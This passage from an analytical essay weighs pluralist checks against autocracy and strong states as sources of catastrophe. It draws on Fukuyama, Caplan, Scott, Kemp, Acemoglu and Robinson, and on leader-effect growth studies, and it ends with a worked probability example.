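Their main example compares Syria and Lebanon. Before 2011 Syria looked stable under the Assads, while Lebanon had been through a long civil war and the assassination of a former prime minister. By the end of 2013 more than 100,000 people had died in Syria's civil war, and Lebanon's rate of violent death that year was lower than that of Washington, D.C. Taleb had written in 2007, before the war, that Syria faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy.

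Taleb and Treverton name five sources of fragility: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change and no record of surviving big shocks. But they support the list with selected cases and never test it across all countries, and some of the cases fit badly. Before the war, Syria had a fairly diverse economy and low foreign debt, and its regime had survived an uprising in 1982 and a succession in 2000. They call debt perhaps the most critical source of fragility, yet they find no signs of fragility in Italy, whose public debt was then well over 100% of national income.

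Their predictions have had mixed results since then. Venezuela, which they called fragile, suffered an economic collapse. But Saudi Arabia, their "easy call" for fragility, was still a stable monarchy ten years later, while Lebanon defaulted on its debt in 2020 and fell into a severe depression. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They also say that political change makes a country stable only if the swings are moderate, like those between Britain's Labour and Conservative parties, so pluralism with much larger swings might not be stabilizing.

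### The bad emperor

In *China's Bad Emperor Problem* (2012), Fukuyama accepts that a capable central government with few checks "can do wonders when the leadership is good". It can take large decisions quickly, without building coalitions or fighting lawsuits, and it can resist popular pressure for bad policies. But nobody has found a way to guarantee good leaders. China trained its officials in Confucian ethics for centuries and still got the Empress Wu, who killed much of the Tang aristocracy, and the Wanli Emperor, who refused for nearly a decade to leave his palace or sign documents. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and nobody could stop him until he died.

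After Mao, the Chinese Communist Party tried to limit its leaders' power with its own rules. The nine members of its top committee shared responsibility, presidents served no more than ten years, and nobody over 67 could join the committee. Francis Fukuyama warned in 2012 that no court enforced these rules, so a leader who was powerful enough could overturn them. In 2018, Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms. Fukuyama, in *China's 'bad emperor' returns*, contrasts this with Colombia, where the constitutional court refused to let Álvaro Uribe, a popular president, seek a third term.

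The Chinese case supports his claim that a party's internal rules are a weak check on a leader who controls the party. It doesn't show how often bad emperors arise or how much worse they are than bad presidents. That would take statistics on many leaders. Kleinfeld compares dictatorship to a roulette wheel on which almost every number loses. She counts at most one largely benevolent dictator in the twentieth century, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, plus Rwanda's Paul Kagame, who she thinks is drifting towards repression. But her tally is informal, and most of the dictators she counts as bad were thieves or bullies who never caused a catastrophe.

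Fukuyama also admits that democracies sometimes elect monsters, such as Hitler. He claims only that law and elections put large obstacles in a bad emperor's way, though in Germany those obstacles were not large enough to stop Hitler.

### Must a dictator please the public?

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that every government, including a dictatorship, must follow public opinion in the long run, because the majority will overthrow one that doesn't. Democracies and dictatorships with the same public opinion would therefore end up with the same policies, and democracy's advantage would be that it gets there with less bloodshed. Bryan Caplan reconstructs and criticises this argument in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007).

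In 1927 Mises used Lenin as an example. Russian peasants wanted land of their own and opposed collective farms, so the Bolsheviks gave them land to stay in power. A year later Stalin began taking it away. By 1933 he had almost eliminated private farming and millions had died, yet he kept power for another twenty years. Caplan finds it hard to think of a better counterexample.

He explains Stalin's survival partly with an argument from the economist Gordon Tullock. People who want a dictator gone may still be unwilling to fight him, because one person hardly affects the outcome. In Tullock's illustration, an extra rebel raises the chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, or by one in 100,000. If joining also added one percentage point to the rebel's risk of death, a purely selfish person would join only if he valued the new government a thousand times as much as his own life. Even when people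 know that most others hate the regime, someone still has to move first, and the regime can punish whoever does.

Caplan adds that revolutions are dangerous even when they are sure to succeed. If people expect a 10% chance of dying in one, they will put up with any ruler who seems less bad than that risk. In a democracy they can change the government just by going to vote.

Tullock wrote in 1987 that he knew of no clear case in which a people had risen up and removed a tyrant. Two years later, mass protests helped bring down communist governments across Eastern Europe. This suggests that he underestimated popular revolt, although several of those governments fell partly because their leaders, or Moscow, would not use enough force to save them.

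Caplan agrees with Mises that dictators' policies are often popular. After Pinochet gave up power in Chile, for example, elected governments did little to restore the socialism he had overthrown. Caplan thinks this is because dictators usually share their subjects' values and people come to like what they are used to. Most dictators may therefore rarely use their freedom to defy the public. But Caplan also thinks that while Olson's stationary bandit may have a reason to govern well, a dictator who is already immensely rich may care more about ideology or vanity than about further wealth. The risk of catastrophe comes from the few who, like Stalin, make full use of their freedom to defy the public.

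### Gridlock, short horizons and ignorant voters

Madison conceded that a minority faction could "clog the administration". Fukuyama calls the modern form of this problem *vetocracy*, in which so many groups can block decisions that the government is paralysed. He argues in Persuasion that the United States has become a vetocracy, but he would loosen its checks only a little. Pluralists also reply that dictators are less free than they look. According to Liberal Currents, they have to buy off the officers or party bosses who keep them in power, and may arrest capable officials in case they become rivals.

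These replies are good when delay only means that an airport runway opens late. They are weaker when only quick action could prevent mass death, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, because a body that can block a terrible decision can usually block a life-saving one too. Pluralists have no agreed way of telling how many checks are too many. Madison wanted a stronger executive but worried that a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

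Elections may also make politicians short-sighted. Madison wrote that "remote considerations" rarely prevail over a party's immediate interest. He hoped that elected representatives would take a longer view than the public, and he accepted permanent tenure for judges. Olson pointed out that insecure autocrats are short-sighted too, but this doesn't answer Bell's argument that leaders who don't face regular elections can plan further ahead.

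Mises and Caplan believe that majorities hold mistaken views about economics and foreign policy and vote for policies that hurt them. Caplan notes that a dictator who wanted to maximise national wealth would choose better economic policies than such voters. Popper argued that democracy doesn't need wise voters, since their job is only to remove bad rulers. This works when people can see a failure and trace it to a government, but it works badly for prevention because voters seldom notice a disaster that didn't happen. They may vote out a government that spent money preparing for a pandemic and re-elect one that was merely lucky.

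### When one party holds every office

Madison assumed that ambitious officials would defend the powers of their own offices. Party politics weakens that incentive, because a legislator whose career depends on the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by resisting him. Suppose a legislature, a court and a state government each have a one-in-five chance of failing to stop a leader who tries to seize power. The chance that all three fail is less than 1% if they fail independently, but 20% if one party controls all three and they always fail together.

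El Salvador shows how quickly this can happen. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the legislature and replaced the constitutional court's judges on the new assembly's first day. The new judges let him run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. In the United States, too, one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025, the year the country dropped out of V-Dem's class of liberal democracies.

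Pluralists recommend staggered elections, long terms for judges, and state governments with powers of their own, so that a party has to win many contests over several years before it controls everything. These measures give the opposition time to recover. They protect much less well against a party popular enough to keep winning, which can lawfully fill one body after another. Its voters may discover only when they try to remove the government that they no longer can.

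## The case that the state's own size and power is the danger

If one popular party can capture every office in a country, the harm it does will depend on what the state can do. Writers in the third camp therefore worry less about how a country picks its rulers than about how much power whoever takes over will have. They disagree about what makes a state dangerous. Leopold Kohr blamed its size, James C. Scott its ability to remake society by force, and Luke Kemp the hierarchies it rests on.

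### Kohr on size

In *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957), Kohr, an Austrian-born economist, argued that states attack others once they become strong enough to believe that nobody can stop them. He compared this threshold to the critical mass of a bomb and held that a country past it turns aggressive, whatever its ideology or its leaders' earlier intentions. He proposed splitting the great powers into states too small to dominate one another. He thought these states would still fight, but that their wars would be small. He did not expect this to happen, and wrote only "No!" in answer to the chapter's question of whether anyone would do it.

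Solari (2020) argues that Kohr cared mainly about proportion, meaning that institutions should stay on a human scale, and that "small is beautiful" is too crude a summary of his view.

Size is a poor guide to aggression, however. The United States could have overrun Canada at almost any time in the twentieth century and never tried. Size has also become a worse guide to destructive power since Kohr wrote. North Korea has about 26 million people and nuclear weapons. If weapons of mass destruction become cheap, a thousand small states might each have an arsenal, and wars between them would not stay small.

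### Scott's four conditions

Scott, a political scientist, set out to explain why governments that meant to improve people's lives sometimes ruined them instead. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he traced the worst cases to a combination of four things:

- **Legibility.** Officials have maps, registers and statistics that reduce a society to a form they can administer.
- **High modernism.** Planners are so confident in science and technical progress that they think they can redesign a whole society.
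- **An authoritarian state.** The government is willing and able to force the plan through.
- **A prostrate civil society.** War, revolution or colonial rule has left people too weak to resist.

Scott, as quoted in *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), says that legibility supplies the "capacity" for social engineering and the authoritarian state supplies the "determination". He didn't think legibility was sinister in itself, and according to *High Modernism* (2014), he called such tools vital to welfare and freedom.

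His opening example, German forestry, shows how a plan that ignores what local people know can look successful for a very long time. As DeLong (1999) retells it in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, foresters replaced mixed woodland with single-species stands of spruce and pine and cleared away the underbrush. The owners grew rich for about a century. But the clearing had depleted the soil, and trees of the same age and species fell together in storms and caught the same pests.

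Tanzania offers a useful comparison with Soviet collectivisation. Between 1973 and 1976 President Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages, where it hoped to provide schools, clinics and clean water. Many ended up on poor soil or far from their fields, and crowding encouraged cholera. But the Tanzanian state was fairly weak, and peasants fled, smuggled and stalled, which limited the damage. Stalin had a much stronger state, and DeLong reports Scott's view that new archival evidence supports the high estimates of collectivisation's death toll. This fits the claim that state capacity makes a bad plan deadlier, but it can't settle the matter because the two rulers also had different aims. Nyerere was trying to deliver services, while Stalin wanted, and got, grain and control of the countryside.

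Scott only partly supports the view that the form of government matters little. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of the book, he names three barriers to such schemes: a belief in private life that the state may not touch, an economy too complex to manage from above, and working representative institutions. He calls the last "by far" the most important. He also concedes that nineteenth-century doctors and engineers with the same faith in planning could have saved millions of lives, and that popular prejudice and vested interests often stood in their way. A state that lacks the power to force farmers into villages may also lack the power to carry out useful programs such as vaccination.

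### Kemp's Goliaths

Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, spent seven years on *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which according to Scoop covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He considers the word "civilisation" propaganda and uses *Goliath* instead, meaning a collection of hierarchies enforced by violence, such as emperor over subject, master over slave and men over women.

Kemp said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that three conditions allowed Goliaths to form. The first was food that rulers could see, steal and store. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps for years. People in New Guinea began farming about as early as Egyptians did, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which soon rot, and they never formed a state. The second was a weapon that a small group could monopolise, such as the bronze sword. The third was "caged land", which people could not easily leave. Rulers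 had to bargain with people who could leave.

The curse is that power attracts more power. Elites take a growing share, and inequality, corruption and over-expansion eventually bring the society down. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* reports Kemp's estimate that very large empires lasted 155 years on average, and states that their birth and expansion usually killed more people than their fall. According to the abstract of NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), Kemp thinks past collapses were good for most people but that this will change. He believes the world now lives inside one global Goliath, so the next collapse would leave few places untouched.

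Some of his own evidence counts against the idea that size is the problem. Mohenjo-daro, in the Indus valley, may have had 40,000 inhabitants, and archaeologists have found no clear sign of a ruling hierarchy there. Teotihuacan in Mexico seems to have begun under autocrats who practised human sacrifice, then become surprisingly equal, perhaps after a revolt. Archaeologists base these interpretations on house sizes and the absence of palaces, since no written account survives.

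It is harder to establish that inequality causes collapse. Nearly every large premodern state was unequal and eventually ended, so inequality before a collapse proves little by itself. Kemp would need to show that more unequal states collapsed sooner or more severely than otherwise similar ones.

Reviewers have been most critical of his remedies, which include citizens' assemblies, heavier taxes on wealth and the break-up of technology monopolies. The Irish Times (2025) called them "far too vague". Ted Trainer, in Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), asks how anyone could carry them out in a society that Goliaths already run. The proposals are also in tension with the diagnosis, because only a capable state could tax billionaires or break up their companies.

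### One ruler or many

Even if every state is dangerous, a civilisation may be safer with many of them. If any ruler had a one-in-ten chance per generation of imposing a policy that killed a tenth of his subjects, a single ruler of 100 million people would kill ten million of them in one generation out of ten, on average. If ten independent rulers governed ten million people each, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would cause such a disaster in any generation, but almost no chance that all ten would.

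The average death toll is the same in both cases, a million per generation. Division helps afterwards, because unharmed states can take in refugees, copy what worked elsewhere and avoid what failed. If a mistake is permanent, part of the civilisation still escapes it. These benefits shrink when rulers copy each other's mistakes, as communist governments did when they collectivised their farms one after another.

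The best historical comparison is between China and Europe. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, calculate that a single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Western Europe never reunited for long after Rome fell, and the continent had 114 independent states by 1300. They argue that China faced one severe threat, from nomads on its northern border, which small states could not resist alone. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, and a distant capital could not deal with all of them well. They estimate that each extra nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of Chinese unification by about 6 to 8 percentage points.

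Because Europe was divided, its states fought one another far more often, and in the eighteenth century they collected roughly four times as much tax per head as China did. When China was at peace, its population grew faster.

But China's disasters were worse. Before 1750, China had five wars that each killed more than five million people, while Europe had two. China's population fell by about a third during the Mongol conquest. Most victims of such wars died of hunger and disease as the administration of a whole empire collapsed. In Europe, one state could fall while its neighbours kept functioning, and the only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome was the Black Death. Ko and colleagues call the estimates of war deaths "highly speculative" and rely only on their rough scale.

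The comparison has a serious weakness as evidence about unity. The nomads who pushed China to unite also took part in its deadliest wars, and China lay in the path of six of the seven great nomadic invasions, while Europe lay in the path of two. Some of the extra deaths may therefore be due to China's location rather than its government. The data also stop too early to cover powerful modern states. Early modern European states could fight constantly without destroying the continent because their armies were small and their treasuries were often empty. In the twentieth century the same divided system produced two world wars that killed tens of millions. Division may therefore go from safer than unity to more dangerous as states grow stronger.

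Many historians add that rivalry helped Europe innovate. Ko and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's argument that one despot could halt innovation across China, whereas an inventor in Europe could try another court. Columbus, for instance, got Spain to pay for his voyage after the king of Portugal turned him down. But rivals copy dangerous inventions as readily as useful ones, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so.

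### Exit and world government

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, applies the argument to the whole planet in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He supports free trade and a strong presumption for open borders, and opposes world government for similar reasons. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. People choosing where to live, which Somin calls *foot voting*, have good reason to learn about their options because their decision counts. States that want to keep workers and investment also have to govern tolerably well. Nobody could leave a world state, and it would have no neighbours to learn from.

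Somin also worries that a world state might become a dictatorship. He imagines a democratic one with a 1% chance of this each year and puts the risk over a century at 37%, but that is the chance that democracy survives, and the risk is actually 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. A global tyranny would have no freer neighbour whose example might unsettle its subjects, and no rival to deter it from using a nuclear weapon on a rebellious city. Somin guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is "far less than 50 percent", but he thinks even a small risk should count heavily.

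Foot voting protects people only if they can leave and another country will let them in. The poorest and most persecuted often meet neither condition. Somin accepts that a world government might open borders that nation-states now keep closed, although he doubts it would.

### What large states gain

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore model the size of countries as a trade-off. Larger countries spread the cost of public goods over more taxpayers. An army that costs $10 billion a year takes $1,000 from each person in a country of ten million and $100 in a country of 100 million. But a larger population disagrees more about what the government should do, so more people live under policies they dislike.

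The advantages of being a large country depend on trade and war. When tariffs are high, a large country gives its firms a big home market, which a passage quoted in *Leopold Kohr. Read him* (2016) ranks among the most valuable things a government can supply. Free trade lets a small country sell to the world, so it loses much less by being small. External threats push countries to merge, because defence costs less per head when more people share it. Kohr's small states would therefore do best in a peaceful world with open markets, and would have good reason to join together again if markets closed or an aggressor appeared.

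Small states also have trouble dealing with shared dangers. Each pays the full cost of cutting its emissions or monitoring its laboratories, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Somin replies that a few large powers can solve such problems by agreement. The United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan produce most greenhouse gases, and each knows it is big enough that the deal will fail if it cheats. He also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.

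This is a reasonable answer to the case for a world state, but it weakens Kohr's argument, because five large powers can watch one another in a way that five hundred small ones could not. An agreement among the five biggest emitters can also do a great deal even if every other country ignores it. The dangers that led Bostrom to call for global governance are different, because one country that stays out can endanger the rest.

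*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that measures against catastrophe can do more harm than good, a danger it calls *response risk*. Cremer and Kemp think it very risky to give a tiny minority special influence over humanity's fate, and they propose opening such decisions to a much wider public. That would require institutions strong enough to carry out what the public decides.

### The narrow corridor

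Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), reject the idea that a powerful state is dangerous in itself. They compare the power of the state with that of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and otherwise hold officials to account. A state much stronger than society is a *Despotic Leviathan*, such as China's. If society is organised to resist any central authority, the result is an *Absent Leviathan*, where feuds and rigid custom govern people's lives. Liberty survives in the corridor between the two, under a *Shackled Leviathan*, a powerful state that society can hold to account.

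A country stays in the corridor only if, as the state learns to tax and police more effectively, citizens build stronger unions, courts, newspapers and parties to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race between state and society the *Red Queen effect*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Both sides can end up far stronger than they began, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain states that are both very capable and fairly free.

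The effect of a sudden jump in state power therefore depends on where a country starts. In their example, three parts of early modern Europe came under pressure from war. In Prussia, where the ruler was already stronger than the assemblies that voted his taxes, the pressure produced despotism. The Swiss cantons had well-organised citizens, who could control the state that emerged. In Montenegro the clans resisted central authority, and hardly any state emerged. By the same logic, new means of surveillance or tax collection could help a country whose government can barely function, but push one that is already close to despotism out of the corridor. Speed probably matters as much as size. A government can buy a surveillance system in a year or two, while citizens may need decades to build a press and courts able to restrain its use.

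A sceptic can object that the theory is too easy to fit to events afterwards, because whether a country stayed free is itself taken as proof of whether society kept up with the state. A fair test would measure the power of both state and society before the outcome. Researchers could compare how countries with strong and weak civil societies responded to jumps in state power that came from outside, such as an oil discovery or imported police technology. If the theory is right, repression should rise mainly where civil society was already weak. An equal rise in both groups would count against the theory.

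Interwar Germany shows how much the theory depends on its measure of a strong society. Germany had a dense network of clubs and associations, so a simple count would rate its society as strong. Yet Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth found in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017) that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more of these groups. Defenders of the theory can answer that a choir or a bowling club does nothing to restrain a government, but they would then have to specify in advance which organisations do.

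## How much harm one bad leader can do

All three camps assume that it matters who holds power. Pluralists add that it matters less where other people can stop the leader. Economists have tested both claims, mostly using economic growth, because most countries have decades of growth figures and catastrophes are too rare to compare leader by leader.

### When a leader dies in office

Comparing growth under different leaders is weak evidence of how much leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who stays in power. Voters throw out governments in recessions, and coups are less likely when the economy is growing fast. A bad economy may therefore cause a change of leader rather than result from one.

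Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents. The date of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so these deaths change the leader at nearly random times. They left out assassinations because a killer may be reacting to conditions in the country. In 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 leaders died in these ways, and 57 of the deaths had usable growth figures for the periods before and after.

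For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they tested whether the changes were unusually large for the countries concerned, and found that their variance was 31% higher than normal. If leaders made no difference, changes this unusual would turn up about 6% of the time on one of their two tests and about 2% on the other. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared.

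They estimated from the size of these changes that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Replacing an average leader with one better than about 84% of leaders would make a country roughly 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Growth did not rise or fall on average after a leader's death, because good leaders died as well as bad ones, but it changed sharply in some countries. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year.

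The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats in the sample, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and none for the 15 whose countries had them. They report a similar contrast between autocrats with and without a legislature. Pluralists would predict these differences, which suggest that some autocracies have checks that work.

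But these groups are small, and a moderate effect among 22 democratic leaders could easily go unnoticed. A party is not always a check, since Stalin and Mao both ruled through one. The method also detects a leader's influence only if the successor governs differently. When a prime minister dies, the governing party often chooses a colleague with similar views, so growth might stay the same even if prime ministers mattered a great deal. The result could mean either that checks restrain leaders or that democracies choose similar leaders, though only checks help once a bad leader is in office.

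Hereditary monarchy helps separate these explanations, because kings inherited their position regardless of ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies the monarchs of all the major European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Centuries of marriage between relatives had made some of these rulers much less able than others, more or less at random. The paper finds that states did better under abler rulers where the ruler's power was largely unconstrained, but that the ruler's ability had no effect where a parliament checked the monarch. This is good evidence that checks themselves protect a country from a bad ruler, although it concerns incompetence more than cruelty, and premodern states could do far less than modern ones.

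Jones and Olken also found no leader effect in the poorest countries, even under autocrats. They suggest that weak state institutions may limit what a leader can do there. They could not be sure, because that group included only 15 deaths. If they are right, a bad leader becomes more dangerous as his state becomes more capable.

### Picking out the good and the bad

Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, adapted a method economists use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. They first removed the growth shared across a leader's region each year, then treated the rest as the sum of the leader's own effect, a lasting country effect, and luck. Because luck plays a large part, they shrank their estimates heavily towards zero. A leader whose growth record was one point better than another's typically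 got credit for only about 0.17 of a point.

Of 646 leaders who had served at least three years, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the effect on growth from zero for only 44. Autocrats were not over-represented among those 44, since leaders of established democracies made up 36% of them and 27% of the whole group. Of the 18 leaders who were clearly bad for growth, 13 came from the autocratic group, which is almost exactly that group's share of all leaders.

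That group is loosely defined, however, because Easterly and Pennings classify each country once for the whole period. Andreas Papandreou of Greece and Ferenc Gyurcsány of Hungary, both elected prime ministers, therefore count as autocrats. Random year-to-year variation in growth is also larger in these countries, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points against 2.6 in established democracies, and this hides the effects of individual leaders.

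Like Jones and Olken, they estimate that leaders vary more where checks are weaker. The standard deviation of leader quality is 1.35 points in the autocratic group and 1.04 in the democracies, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But even a modest difference in spread can make very bad leaders much more common. If leaders' effects follow a normal curve, about one leader in 76 in the autocratic group would lower annual growth by three points or more, compared with one in 510 in the democracies. These odds are rough, because a normal curve is an unreliable guide to extremes.

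Defenders of strong rule often point to autocrats who made their countries rich, such as Lee Kuan Yew. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examines how common they are, using growth figures for 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counting every regime short of full democracy as an autocracy. By chance alone, about 2.5% of autocrats should have a growth record that looks significantly good, and another 2.5% one that looks significantly bad. The actual figures were 3.3% and 6.8%, so luck could explain the number of good autocrats but not the number of bad ones. When Rizio and Skali ranked all leaders by growth, 27% of autocrats fell into the worst fifth, compared with 14% of democratic leaders. The best fifth included 18% of autocrats and 21% of democratic leaders.

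Rizio and Skali's count attributes to a leader the effects of whatever else was holding the country back, though the pattern held when they allowed for national trends, commodity prices and growth in trading partners. They also compared growth just before and just after autocrats took power. Growth fell sharply when autocrats with bad records took over, but did not rise by a statistically significant amount when those with good records did. They conclude that successful autocrats mostly "ride the wave" of growth that began before them.

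This conclusion is too strong. Their estimates for the successful autocrats are gains of about three to six percentage points, which are too imprecise to rule out zero but don't show that these leaders had no effect. They also selected the bad autocrats for low growth during their terms, so part of the fall in growth when those autocrats took power results from the selection. Their count is more convincing than this second test, and it suggests that an autocrat is more likely to be clearly bad than clearly good.

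### Why growth is a weak stand-in for catastrophe

China's economy grew on average under Mao, even though the famine caused by his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. A government can also murder a small minority without much effect on national income. Conversely, many leaders preside over a slump in which nobody starves.

Easterly and Pennings's list of clearly bad leaders shows that a leader's growth record can be a poor guide to whether he caused a catastrophe. The list includes Idi Amin of Uganda, whose regime murdered many thousands of people, but also Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon, partly because Western Europe was growing faster than the United States at the time. Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, ranks last. His coup led other countries to impose trade sanctions, which crippled the economy.

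Easterly and Pennings also dropped every year in which income per head changed by more than 40%, because a few such figures can distort the results and different datasets disagree about them. Some of the largest changes were in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide and Lebanon during its civil war. Dropping these years is reasonable in a study of growth, but it removes some of the years that matter most for judging the risk of catastrophe. The remaining figures may also be too favorable to autocracies. Easterly and Pennings cite work by Martinez, who compared official statistics with the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies overstate their growth.

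Two studies also examined outcomes closer to disaster. Jones and Olken looked for changes in foreign and civil wars after leaders died and found none, but wars are rare, and they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Rizio and Skali counted years when the economy shrank by 2% or more. About 15% of autocrats had significantly more of these years than expected, and none had significantly fewer. So autocrats don't seem to make up for their worse average record by being better at avoiding slumps. A 2% slump is much less severe than a famine, though, and none of these studies measures how often leaders cause mass death.

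### Who seeks unchecked power

If cruel people were no more likely than anyone else to become rulers, there would be few cruel rulers. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that they are more likely to, especially where power is unchecked. By a *malevolent* person they mean someone who scores very high on at least some of four traits:

- *Machiavellianism*, or manipulating other people for one's own ends with no concern for morality
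- *narcissism*, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- *psychopathy*, which combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt
- *sadism*, or taking pleasure in other people's pain

Mild forms of these traits are common. Althaus and Baumann focus on the few people who would, for example, kill former friends to strengthen their hold on power.

Narcissistic and Machiavellian people may want high office more than others do, because they often crave power and fame. They also have an advantage when rivals settle a contest by betrayal and murder, since anyone unwilling to do the same is likely to lose. Revolutions and the breakdown of law create these conditions, and many dictatorships begin this way. The most dangerous candidates are hard to spot because they have enough self-control to hide their character. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and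 Churchill and Truman both thought for a time that they could rely on Stalin. People who see through such a leader may not dare to say so, and if they do, others can dismiss the accusation as slander.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Psychologists have found that people with these traits are more likely to support political violence, but they have mostly studied ordinary volunteers. Much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners, which leaves out people who were never caught. Stalin can't be tested, and people who judge his personality now already know what he did. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists probably notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused great harm. Their main cases, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, are also among the deadliest rulers in history, so we can't learn from them how many malevolent leaders did little damage. A fairer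 test would rate many leaders on what people knew about them before they took power, and then compare the death tolls.

Power may also corrupt people who were fairly decent when they gained it. Althaus and Baumann think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers, such as international conflict and extremism, "fairly weak". But Khrushchev and Gorbachev held broadly the same ideology as Stalin and did far less harm, which suggests that the individual leader also mattered.

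Althaus and Baumann think democracies probably choose more trustworthy leaders, but elections are also fiercely competitive, and some voters like ruthless candidates. In expert ratings they cite, politicians with autocratic tendencies scored higher on malevolent traits than the average politician, and many of them had won a majority of the vote. A lottery or hereditary monarchy would at least give power to malevolent people no more often than they occur in the population. The way leaders are selected is therefore a clearer reason to have checks on their power than to have elections.

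A leader can cause a disaster through error as well as malice, and the risk is greater if his advisers are afraid to tell him he is wrong.

### A worked example

The more often a country changes leaders, the more chances it has of getting a bad one, so its checks have to be good enough to make up for this. To illustrate how good, suppose every leader has a 5% chance of attempting something disastrous, through malice or by mistake. An autocracy with no checks and five leaders in a century then has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, chance of at least one disaster.

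A pluralist country has 20 leaders in the same century, so it has four times as many chances of getting a bad one. If its checks stop nine attempts in ten, each leader has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the risk over the century is 9.5%. If they stop only half, the risk is 39.7%, much higher than the autocracy's. The two countries are equally safe when the checks stop about three attempts in four.

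The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In Rizio and Skali's data, autocrats ruled for 9.1 years on average and democratic leaders for 5.7, which works out at about 11 autocrats or 17 democratic leaders a century. The table shows how the result changes with these numbers, and with how likely an autocrat is to cause a disaster.

| Assumption | Risk in autocracy | Pluralist risk, checks stop 90% | Pluralist risk, checks stop 50% | Checks must stop at least |
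|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 5 autocrats, 20 elected leaders | 22.6% | 9.5% | 39.7% | about 75% |
| 11 autocrats, 17 elected leaders | 43.1% | 8.2% | 35.0% | about 35% |
| Starting case, but each autocrat's chance is 10% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 39.7% | about 48% |
| Starting case, but each autocrat's chance is 2.5% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 39.7% | about 87% |

Using realistic lengths of rule helps the pluralist side a great deal, because autocrats stay in power for much less time than the starting case assumes. If Althaus and Baumann are right that unchecked office attracts worse people, the third row is more accurate. The last row fits Bell's argument that a party can choose leaders by their record in lower posts. It also fits an autocracy whose ruling party can stop half of what a bad leader attempts.

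Nobody has measured how often checks stop a leader who attempts something disastrous. The evidence on growth and on European monarchs suggests that checks restrain leaders considerably in ordinary government. But a legislature that can block a bad budget may be much less able to stop a president who is arresting its members.

The simplest effect of growing state power is that each disaster kills more people. In the starting case, where checks stop 90% of attempts, the autocracy averages 0.25 disasters a century and the pluralist country 0.1. If each disaster kills one million people, the autocracy averages 250,000 deaths a century and the pluralist country 100,000. If each kills ten million, the averages are 2.5 million and one million. The ratio and the share of attempts that checks must stop stay the same, but choosing the wrong system leads to ten times as many extra deaths.

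This matters if checks cause deaths by delaying useful action. Suppose delay causes 200,000 deaths a century in the pluralist country. If each disaster kills one million people, the pluralist country's total is 300,000, slightly worse than the autocracy's. If each kills ten million, the total is 1.2 million, less than half the autocracy's. But a more capable state can also save more people, so delay may cause more deaths as well. If deaths from delay also rise tenfold, to two million, the pluralist total is three million and the autocracy is still slightly safer. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether a state's power to do harm grows faster than its power to prevent it.

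State power may also weaken the checks. A leader who can read everyone's messages could blackmail judges or find out which legislators plan to vote against him. If checks stop 70% of attempts instead of 90%, the pluralist country's risk rises from 9.5% to 26.1%, which is higher than the autocracy's. The autocracy's risk stays the same because it had no checks to weaken. Pluralists therefore have the most to fear from technology that helps a leader evade checks.

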